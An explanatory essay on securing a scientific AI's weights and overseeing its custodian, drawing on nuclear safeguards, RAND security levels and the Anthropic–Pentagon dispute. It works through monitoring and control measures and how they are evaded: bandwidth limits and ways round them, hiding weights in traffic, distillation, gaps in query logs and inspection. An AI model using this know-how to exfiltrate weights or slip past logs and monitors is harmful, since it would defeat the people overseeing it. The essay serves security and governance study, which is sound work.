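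Outsiders have checked parts of this work. Early in 2026, a staff member at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI use and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises another part of the company's February risk report, on AI systems that do AI research. Neither exercise tested whether somebody could steal the weights. Anthropic has promised a policy proposal on evaluators who would work inside AI companies with access to internal information. Such evaluators might be able to test whether the weights could be stolen.

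### Getting two terabytes out of the building

Weights are large, which helps the people guarding them. Suppose the institute's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second can transfer them in 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. At 10 megabits a second, the transfer takes 18.5 days.

A slow connection therefore provides delay, as a strong vault door does. Detection might consist of a daily comparison between the data that left the building and the answers that the system gave. If staff then take two hours to confirm an alarm and cut the connection, a thief who starts just after one comparison has 26 hours. On the fast connection, he finishes more than 21 hours before the response, and nobody can pursue the copy. On the slow connection, he has copied only about 6% of the file when staff cut him off, and that part will not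 run. Stopping the theft on the fast connection would require an alarm within about 2.4 hours of the start.

Accounting for outgoing data can be much more precise than a plutonium balance, because a computer can count every byte that leaves. Responding to an alarm is also easier, because a computer can cut the connection automatically. A false alarm interrupts some research but does not put armed guards at risk.

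RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate users, while others thought they would not work and would severely damage the service. Who is right probably depends on the service. A connection of 10 megabits a second can carry about 310,000 tokens a second, at roughly four bytes per token. If each scientist receives 50 tokens a second, it can serve about 6,000 of them at once. That is ample for the institute, as long as the answers are mostly text, but far too little for a company with hundreds of millions of customers.

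A thief can get around the limit in several ways. He can round off the weights from 16 bits each to 4, which makes the model somewhat worse but cuts the slow transfer to 4.6 days. If the limit applies to each machine separately, he can send pieces from many machines at once. An employee can carry the weights out on a pocket-sized drive. The institute will also have to move the weights at full speed when it changes computers, and such transfers are probably a weak point, as transport is for radioactive material.

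A patient thief might hide the weights inside ordinary traffic. If he uses only 5% of the 10-megabit connection, he needs about a year to send the full file, or three months for the compressed one. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether the outputs of its service come from a particular set of weights. Such a check would leave less room to disguise stolen data as answers, but it would not protect the answers themselves. Two pages of text, about 10,000 bytes, take eight thousandths of a second to send, even over the slow connection.

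### Hardware that keeps the weights in

Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them before it can use them. Confidential computing is meant to protect them during use as well. The processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The chip has to prove which software it is running before the institute sends the decryption key.

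This is especially useful on rented computers. The institute's weights sit in the cloud company's building, where the company's staff control the power and can open the cabinets. The institute is somewhat like an IAEA inspector who leaves a camera in the suspect's building, although the cloud company wants to keep its customer and has less reason to cheat. Anthropic expects the problem to grow as it adds new computers from providers whose security varies.

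RAND's experts overwhelmingly regarded confidential computing as the next big step, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists what the field most needed. They ranked confidential computing, which still needed work, fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. The module would take in questions and give out answers but have no command for reading out the weights. *AI Security Priorities* discloses that three of its writers work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits. This is more reason to discount its call for more audits than its support for hardware.

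Such a module would be hard to build for a big model. Two terabytes will not fit on one chip, so the protection has to cover many chips and the connections between them. Attackers can also learn secrets from a machine's power use or timing, which is why RAND's level 5 includes measures such as added noise and answers that always take the same time. The hardware protects only the weights, so somebody with a stolen password can still ask the system how to make a weapon.

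### Employees

RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a major risk, but they disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights could not be secure unless access was cut to perhaps a few dozen people or fewer. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impossible. The number of people with access matters a great deal if would-be thieves are rare. If each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stealing a copy, there is a 63% chance of at least one theft among 1,000 people, but only a 2% chance among 20.

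Employees can do most of their work without reading the weights. A researcher who wants to know why the system gave a strange answer can run tests through software that returns only the results. Anthropic's rule that two people must approve access to the weights resembles the two-person rule in a plutonium vault, but it gives employees less chance to choose an accomplice, because the second person can work in another city and need not be a friend of the first.

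None of this stops an employee from leaving with what she knows. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five levels to the ideas behind a model, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation. Khan similarly took centrifuge knowledge home from the Netherlands. A rival who gets the ideas still has to pay for the training, so this route is slower and more expensive than stealing the model itself. A Scientist AI would depend on unusual training methods, so the ideas behind it might be worth more than those behind a conventional model.

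### Customers and contractors

A scientist with a valid account may lie about why she wants an answer. This is close to obtaining plutonium by fraud, although she has not broken in. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes customers who used Claude models in cyberattacks between December 2025 and August 2026. It concludes that attackers' ability to work faster, against more targets and with fewer people, was a greater danger than the possibility that AI might discover large numbers of software flaws.

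Screening single questions is not enough, because a weapons project can be split into questions that each look innocent. A scientist might ask how a virus survives in air, then about particle sizes, and a month later about growing the virus in quantity. Anthropic is moving towards keeping 30 days of data on its most capable models to find such patterns. This would still fail to connect the last question in the example to the first two, and a longer record would give a thief more answers to steal. A scientific institute could tie each account to a named person and project, which should let it keep fewer records and understand them better.

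Anthropic supervised its contractors far more loosely. From May 2025 to April 2026, its bioweapon filters did not run on any traffic from the people it pays, through outside vendors, to give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had this access and that many of the vendors had inadequate screening. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. This is somewhat reassuring, but the search relied on a later model to recognise dangerous conversations that nobody had flagged at the time.

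Customers can also train another model on the AI's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if somebody collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and the resulting model clearly improves at coding, cyberattacks or biology. Twenty accounts that each collect 25 transcripts a day would reach that number in 20 days. A limit on each account does little to prevent this unless the custodian notices that the accounts are coordinated.

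As a defence, Anthropic shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning and has a smaller model paraphrase much of what the main model writes between steps of a task. In tests, models trained on the altered transcripts improved less at coding and cyberattacks, while the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic does not yet consider the defence highly robust against deliberate attempts to get round it.

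This defence would suit a scientific AI poorly. Scientists need to examine the reasons for an answer, and Bengio and colleagues want users to be able to question every step of an argument. But detailed explanations with honest probabilities are also excellent material for training a copy. The institute could give full explanations only to users it knows well, but some of those users may be careless with the explanations.

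Anthropic points out that stealing the weights becomes comparatively more attractive as it closes the other routes to an unfiltered model, so better control of customers may also increase the temptation to steal them.

### Foreign intelligence services

A state has the most to gain from stealing a scientific AI. It has the computers to run the model, the laboratories to use its answers, and good reason to keep the theft secret. A criminal may expose the theft by trying to sell the weights, but an intelligence service can use them for years without anyone else seeing them.

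An attack can also cost a state less than the price of its tools suggests. A software flaw that costs $500,000 to find may look too expensive to use against one research institute, but an intelligence service that already has it for other operations pays little to use it again. RAND estimates that leading cyber powers carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, with only a handful getting top priority. The institute's safety therefore depends partly on how much a foreign government wants its model, which will change as the model improves.

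Gekker and colleagues argue that AI companies face state threats that no company can deal with alone, and their specialists ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage first in importance. An institute can improve its own security, but only a government can expel diplomats or impose sanctions. Deterrence is difficult because a foreign service may expect its theft to go unnoticed, and if the theft is discovered years later, the evidence of who did it may be poor. The threat of retaliation works best if the government can identify thieves quickly, which again depends on the institute's records.

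Gekker and colleagues also want governments to share secret warnings about attacks, adapt personnel vetting to people with access to sensitive AI, and help pay for protection that makes no commercial sense. These requests are reasonable, since a company can call an applicant's former employers but cannot search intelligence files to see whether a foreign service has approached her. RAND likewise thought that reaching level 5 would probably take help from the national security community. But this help would bring the host government closer to the weights, which is a danger if the government wants to misuse them.

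Government help could come with obligations. RAND has studied how the United States might make AI developers follow security standards, using the rules for the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries as examples. It concluded that such a system needs capable leadership, clear requirements, compliance checks and penalties for violations. Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework to policymakers in June that would class the unauthorised removal of a leading model's weights as a critical safety incident. A legal duty to report such incidents would go further than the IAEA's voluntary database, though it would not reveal copying that nobody had noticed.

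### Will rivals catch up anyway?

Heavy security may seem pointless if a similar model will soon be free to download. Many developers publish their models' weights, and the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of these open models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January. On this view, the custodian spends a great deal of money to delay a thief by only a few months.

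The estimate comes from an index combining many tests of ability. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. So the lag in months depends a good deal on how one converts points into time. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, estimates that the lag has ranged from roughly three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and warns that the tests use simpler set-ups than people do in practice. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

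An average over many abilities can also hide a longer lead in a dangerous one. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models' lag in cyber abilities at six to seven months. There is no comparable figure for the ability to design pathogens or weapons, which would matter more for a scientific AI. A Scientist AI might also have no close rivals, because other companies are building agents by different methods. If open models keep up partly because their makers train them on closed models' answers, better security would lengthen the lag.

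Even a lag of a few months can be valuable. Software companies could use the time to repair flaws that the model has found, and health agencies could prepare for a pathogen that it has shown to be possible. But four months is not long enough to develop and distribute most vaccines. If dangerous abilities become freely available that quickly, no custodian can keep them out of the wrong hands for long, and governments would do better to spend more on defences against the resulting weapons.

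The objection does help to decide how much protection is enough. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a stolen can of it will stay usable for thousands of years. Stolen model weights lose much of their value once an equally good model is freely available. If that takes four months, a hidden transfer that needs a year is hardly worth attempting, but one that takes 18.5 days still is. The institute should base its limits on how long it expects to lead in the most dangerous subjects, which may be much longer than the four-month average.

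## Misuse by the custodian or its government

The director of the research institute can misuse the system without smuggling the weights out over a slow connection. She can tell her staff to switch off the screening copy for one project and have two engineers approve her access. She can then ask the system whatever she likes, and the security staff would see an authorised request.

### What would count as diversion

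The people lawfully in charge of a scientific AI divert it when they use it for a forbidden purpose or order others to do so. A government might use it to design a pathogen or improve a bomb. A president who intended to stay in office after losing an election might ask it which army officers would probably resist and which messages would keep protesters at home.

When a government diverts plutonium, an inventory can show that material is missing. Staff could run an AI on a weapon design overnight and return it to cancer research in the morning with its weights unchanged, so checking the weights would not reveal the misuse. The AI may also answer in a minute, while the IAEA's shortest timeliness goal for detecting diversion is one month. The government would still have to build the weapon, which leaves some time for detection. A coup may leave less time because it may need only people who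 already work for the president.

Any of this counts as diversion only if a rule forbids it. The NPT supplies such a rule for nuclear material in countries without nuclear weapons, so an inspector who finds plutonium missing does not have to argue that bombs are forbidden. No treaty sets out what a government may not do with an AI. The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing such weapons, whatever tool is used, but it has no inspectors. Without a rule, an inspector could report what the director had asked the system but could not report a violation.

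A rule against misuse would be hard to write, because the same answer can serve peaceful and harmful work. One option is to forbid purposes, such as weapons design, but inspectors would then have to guess at users' motives. Another is to forbid certain subjects unless an agreed panel approves the work. The easiest rule to inspect would be a procedural one that bans any query outside an agreed log. An unlogged query would then be a violation whatever its purpose, much as an undeclared can of plutonium is. But this rule would also catch harmless shortcuts, and a government could follow it while asking the system to help design a weapon.

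### Who should have had Mythos?

Anthropic had no such rule to follow in April 2026, when it decided who could use Claude Mythos. The model had found thousands of software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Whoever finds a flaw can repair or exploit it, so Anthropic gave the model only to a small group of firms, to let them secure vital systems first. According to *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* (Nolan, 2026), all the firms in the first group were American technology companies. The Bank of England had to press for access for British banks, while the White House was already arranging it for federal departments.

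Yoshua Bengio complained to Nolan that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else". He wants an agency to oversee such decisions, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines, and an international agreement that includes China. This follows from his earlier position in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025), which named three kinds of catastrophic risk: destruction by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and AI that escapes control. A custodian that locks up its model reduces the risk from weak actors but may add to the power of strong ones.

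The case for restricted release is fairly strong in the short run. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone, attackers could have started at once, while defenders would still have had to write patches and get millions of people to install them. The first firms to get access also made software that much of the world depends on, so a bank in Lagos could benefit from a patched operating system without using Mythos. Bengio does not want open release either. He told Nolan that freely downloadable models with such abilities could be even more dangerous, because users can remove their safety filters.

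The disagreement is therefore mostly about who draws up the list. A public agency might have chosen nearly the same firms, but it could have been required to give reasons, and a bank it left out could have appealed. The agency would probably have been slower, and an American one might also have put American banks first.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In its dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, Anthropic tried to limit the department's power. A judge set out the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms on which the department used Claude had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic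 to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive publicly defended the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He also argued that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Anthropic accepts that operational decisions belong to the military and says that its limits concern only these two broad kinds of use.

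Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026). But he also said that the Pentagon would let no company "dictate the terms" of its operational decisions, Common Dreams reports. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later argued that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, warns that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in military operations.

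If both sides meant what they said, they were arguing about who decides when a use is unacceptable, not about whether to build a surveillance state. The Pentagon has a good point that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Its reliance on the word "lawful" is weaker, because the government does much to shape the law and often interprets it in secret.

On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied it was essential. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth told defence contractors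 to stop doing business with the company.

The department had relied on two statutes, so the case went to two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, although the department remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates to it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). It also found that Hegseth had acted because the negotiations failed, not because of Anthropic's public statements. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's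 *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broad legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

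Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays his CNBC interview, quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management. The restrictions he describes are much broader than the two exceptions in the court record. The article also says that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

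Judge Lin's order describes Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon as purely contractual, a detail that matters more for a scientific AI than who wins the case. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits and could not directly see how the department used the model. The version of Claude for national security agencies gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores. If the Pentagon had accepted both limits and then broken them, Anthropic might never have found out.

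### Does a custodian need an outside check?

The argument for one has four premises:

1. Strong security keeps outsiders away from the AI.
2. It does not constrain the people who command it, because the security staff obey them.
3. Those people, or their successors, may want to misuse the AI, and the harm could be very great.
4. Nothing else in the institution or its country would reliably stop them.

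If all four premises are true, someone outside the custodian's command should check how it uses the AI. The first two are fairly safe to assume, although current security would probably not keep out the most capable states. The third can be true even if the present director is trustworthy, because even a 1% chance of a serious attempt each year would come to about 18% over 20 years. The fourth is the most open to dispute, because a custodian already faces checks from its own staff, rival holders of power, the courts and its customers.

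Staff may refuse to take part in misuse, or may expose it. People in the industry will sometimes oppose a government in public. Employees of OpenAI and Google, for example, filed a brief in support of Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But that dispute was already public, whereas misuse of an AI may be secret and involve very few people. If each participant has a 5% chance of exposing a project, one with 200 people is almost certain to come out, while one with five people has only a 23% chance. Building a weapon still takes people, so dissent is probably more useful against weapons projects than against a small group planning a coup.

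Control can also be divided, for example by splitting the key that decrypts the weights among five bodies, at least three of which would have to agree before the system runs for a new purpose. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes similar proposals that would require several governments to approve a large training run, but found no prototype and rates the idea speculative. Divided control is the only one of these restraints that could stop misuse before it starts. It fails if one government can give orders to three of the five bodies, or if whoever runs the computers can copy the weights once they are decrypted. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic kept to its own terms, but Hegseth told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

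Courts gave Anthropic a serious hearing, and one ruled against the president within six months. But the judges were asked to review only the penalty, not what the Pentagon did with Claude. In April, the appeals court had declined to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage military purchases of AI during a war. A court also needs somebody to bring a case, and the victims of secret misuse may not know about it.

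Reputation also restrains the custodian, since an institute that serves scientists all over the world would lose many of them if it were caught designing weapons. A government that expects to gain a decisive weapon may care much less about its reputation. A custodian can also lose business by refusing its government. Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation might cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. It refused anyway, which is good evidence that a company can hold out, though it is only one company.

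These restraints could stop some misuse, so the fourth premise is too strong as it stands. But dissent outside the project, lawsuits and public disgrace all depend on somebody learning of the misuse. An outside check would be valuable mainly for supplying that information. It would not need the power to switch the system off, just as IAEA inspectors cannot take plutonium from a government.

### Who could inspect each custodian?

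A company is the easiest custodian to inspect, because its own government can pass a law letting inspectors in and punish the company for lying. Those inspectors would be a reasonable check on greedy or reckless managers but a poor one on misuse that their own government wanted, and having them inside the company would make such misuse easier for the government to arrange. The Defense Production Act threat shows how a government could try to use a company's model without owning it.

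If a government holds the AI, a parliamentary committee, an independent auditor or the courts may still be able to inspect it. These checks can work well where the government obeys them. They offer foreigners less reassurance, since a parliament may willingly let its government design weapons against other countries. Only inspectors from outside the country could give foreigners independent evidence, and the government would have to agree to admit those inspectors, as states did under the NPT.

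An international body would not belong to any one government, and it fits Bengio's idea of AI as a global public good. It would still have a director who could misuse the system, and member states would have to inspect it, perhaps with teams from countries that distrust each other. Its computers would have to be in some country, which could cut the power, recruit the staff or send in soldiers, as Russia did at Zaporizhzhia. Spreading the computers over three countries would make a seizure less useful only if no single site held a complete copy of the weights.

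The nuclear precedent for such a body is discouraging. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the American plans of 1946 to give an international organisation control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the version presented to the United Nations because, according to one of the works, it believed the plan would cement American dominance. The same work argues that the NPT became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from stopping further spread. If that is right, the countries that lead in AI are unlikely to hand over control of it while they still expect to win.

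### Five proposed checks

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's AI work. They assume that the cheat is a well-funded state, so their proposals are more relevant here than most security advice. They and Ansari focus mainly on large training runs. An already trained scientific AI is a harder case because misusing it takes far less computing.

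**Declared sites.** The custodian would declare every site where it keeps AI chips and how many of each type are there. Inspectors would visit, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Ansari rates physical inspection as usable now. Scher and Thiergart would also track chips from the factory, because a hidden data centre may be hard to find but few plants can make the chips.

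The weakness is that a secret copy needs little hardware. Compressed to 4 bits each, the institute's weights take up 500 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so seven chips could hold them, and a standard server contains eight. Customs records and chip counts may reveal that thousands of chips are missing, but one server could sit undetected in a ministry basement for years.

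**Weights confined to known places.** Inspectors would seal the ports of the computers that hold the weights, check that no drive leaves the room and watch the outgoing connection. They could confirm that the right model was running by computing a fingerprint of its weights (a short number that changes if anybody alters the file) and comparing it with the one on record. Scher and Thiergart think confining weights to a closely watched data centre is one of the more promising ways to monitor every running copy.

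These measures can show that a copy is in the room, but not that it is the only one. A government could duplicate the weights the day before the inspectors arrived, and every later check would still pass. The measures would therefore have to begin before training finished, when the weights were not yet worth copying.

A tamper-evident query log would record each question with its time, the user and the answer, then compute a fingerprint from that entry and the previous fingerprint. If inspectors took a copy of the latest fingerprint every hour, they could detect whether the director had altered any entry more than an hour old, because the change would alter that entry's fingerprint and every later one, which would no longer match the inspectors' copies.

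She can still leave a question out of the log from the start, or ask it on a secret copy of the model. Inspectors could look for missing questions by comparing the log with the amount of work the chips did. Suppose the institute has 1,000 chips, which provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, and each chip produces 100 tokens a second. A weapons project that needs 100,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each would use about 556 chip-hours, or 0.08% of the total. The normal difference between the log and the chips' activity would probably be much larger than that, so inspectors could miss the project, as they can miss a small diversion within material unaccounted for. The comparison would be far better at catching somebody who retrained the model as an agent, if that took tens of thousands of chip-hours.

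Even an accurate log may not be enough to reveal a weapons project, because each question in it can look innocent on its own. The inspectors would need scientists who could recognise a pattern across the questions.

**Hardware verification.** A chip could report its location, what it was running and how much work it had done. To check its location, a trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. If the reply arrives within two thousandths of a second, the chip is at most 300 km away, because no signal travels faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But a government that extracted the chip's secret key could answer the challenge from somewhere else, and knowing where the chip is doesn't reveal what questions the AI is being asked.

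A more ambitious design puts a second processor in a sealed case with the AI chip. This processor would monitor everything that goes in and out, so it could write the query log itself, and it would erase its secrets if anybody opened the case. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one version could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips. In April 2026 Ansari said the idea still needed research. For hardware that measures computing on the chip, he cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development and another four years before it is widespread. By then the institute's model may be obsolete. Ansari sensibly argues for hardware that shows signs of tampering, as IAEA seals do, because nobody can promise hardware that a state could never break.

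Some inspectors would be based permanently at the institute, where they could make unannounced visits, talk to engineers over lunch and notice that a team had moved to a locked floor. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work for many kinds of claim, and neither needs new technology. Interviews and whistleblowers are also the most likely way to find a secret copy elsewhere, because logs and chip counters record only the machines they are attached to.

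Inspectors who stay for years may become friendly with the people they watch, or depend on them for their next job. Rotating inspectors helps, but each newcomer has to learn how the place works. The host state can also keep inspectors out of a room or expel them, as North Korea did. An expulsion would at least be a warning, though the government could go on using the AI afterwards.

### What inspectors could give away

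An inspector who reads the full query log would see unpublished research, companies' plans and perhaps instructions for making a pathogen. A foreign inspector might pass these to her own government, and a thief might bribe her or steal her laptop. Giving inspectors this access is more dangerous than letting them into a nuclear plant, where they can count cans of plutonium without taking any.

One remedy is to let inspectors test the evidence without seeing it. Both sides would agree on a test, such as whether the log contains an unapproved question about a listed pathogen, and a protected computer would run it and report only yes or no. Scher and Thiergart suggest confidential computing for similar tests of AI models, although they doubt that existing chips could resist attack by a state. Both sides would also have to trust the computer. The United States, Russia and the IAEA faced the same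 problem with their sealed instrument for checking weapons plutonium.

Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal up to one bit of information. At 1,000 tests a day, extracting 16 trillion bits of weights would take about 44 million years, so the weights are safe from this method. But two pages of dangerous text contain about 80,000 bits and could leak in 80 days at that rate. The institute would therefore have to limit the number of tests and check their wording.

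Inspectors could also read suspicious entries in a room without phones or network access and report only their conclusions. This protects the secrets fairly well, but it makes an accusation harder to prove. If the inspectors say the log shows weapons work and the government denies it, other countries may have to decide whom to believe without seeing the log.

### What exists in late 2026

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match this. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but nobody can enforce it in court. Illinois, by contrast, requires audits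 of AI developers by law.

The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is especially capable if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ansari notes that the developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but that regulators rely on the developer's own figures for how much computing it used. The Act lets the European Commission demand documents, evaluate a model with help from independent experts, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

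| Arrangement | Whom it suspects | What access it gives | Does it bind governments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The company that invites them | A place inside the company, on terms the company accepts | No |
| White House accord | The companies that signed | An external auditor for each company | No |
| Illinois's audit law | AI developers | What auditors need to check the legal duties | Not the federal government or foreign ones |
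| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Documents and the model itself | Not in military or national security uses |

Embedded evaluators could be the closest equivalent to resident inspectors, because they might notice things that never appear in a document. But a company that can invite them can probably also limit what they see or ask them to leave. An auditor under the accord may be similarly constrained if the company picks and pays her. The Illinois law binds companies more firmly, since they cannot simply withdraw from it, but a US state has no authority over how the federal government uses a model.

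The EU's Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research. The institute's AI might qualify, in which case the strongest of these laws would not apply to it. If the institute sold general access to companies, it would probably lose the exemption.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of overseeing AI, including an IAEA-style model, before the September promises. He judged that the AI companies' voluntary commitments had the weakest design of the six, even though they governed the most capable systems in practice. Two of the more persistent weaknesses across the six were in how well overseers could justify their decisions to the people affected and how well those people could challenge them. Rost acknowledges that these are one researcher's ratings, but the new arrangements do little about either weakness. None of them gives a scientist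 in Kenya, for example, a way to ask what an American company's model is doing for the American government.

All four arrangements are designed to detect misconduct by the company. In the Pentagon dispute, outsiders would have learned very little from them about whether the department was using Claude for surveillance. An evaluator inside Anthropic could have read the contract and the emails, but not what the department was asking Claude, because Anthropic itself could not see it.
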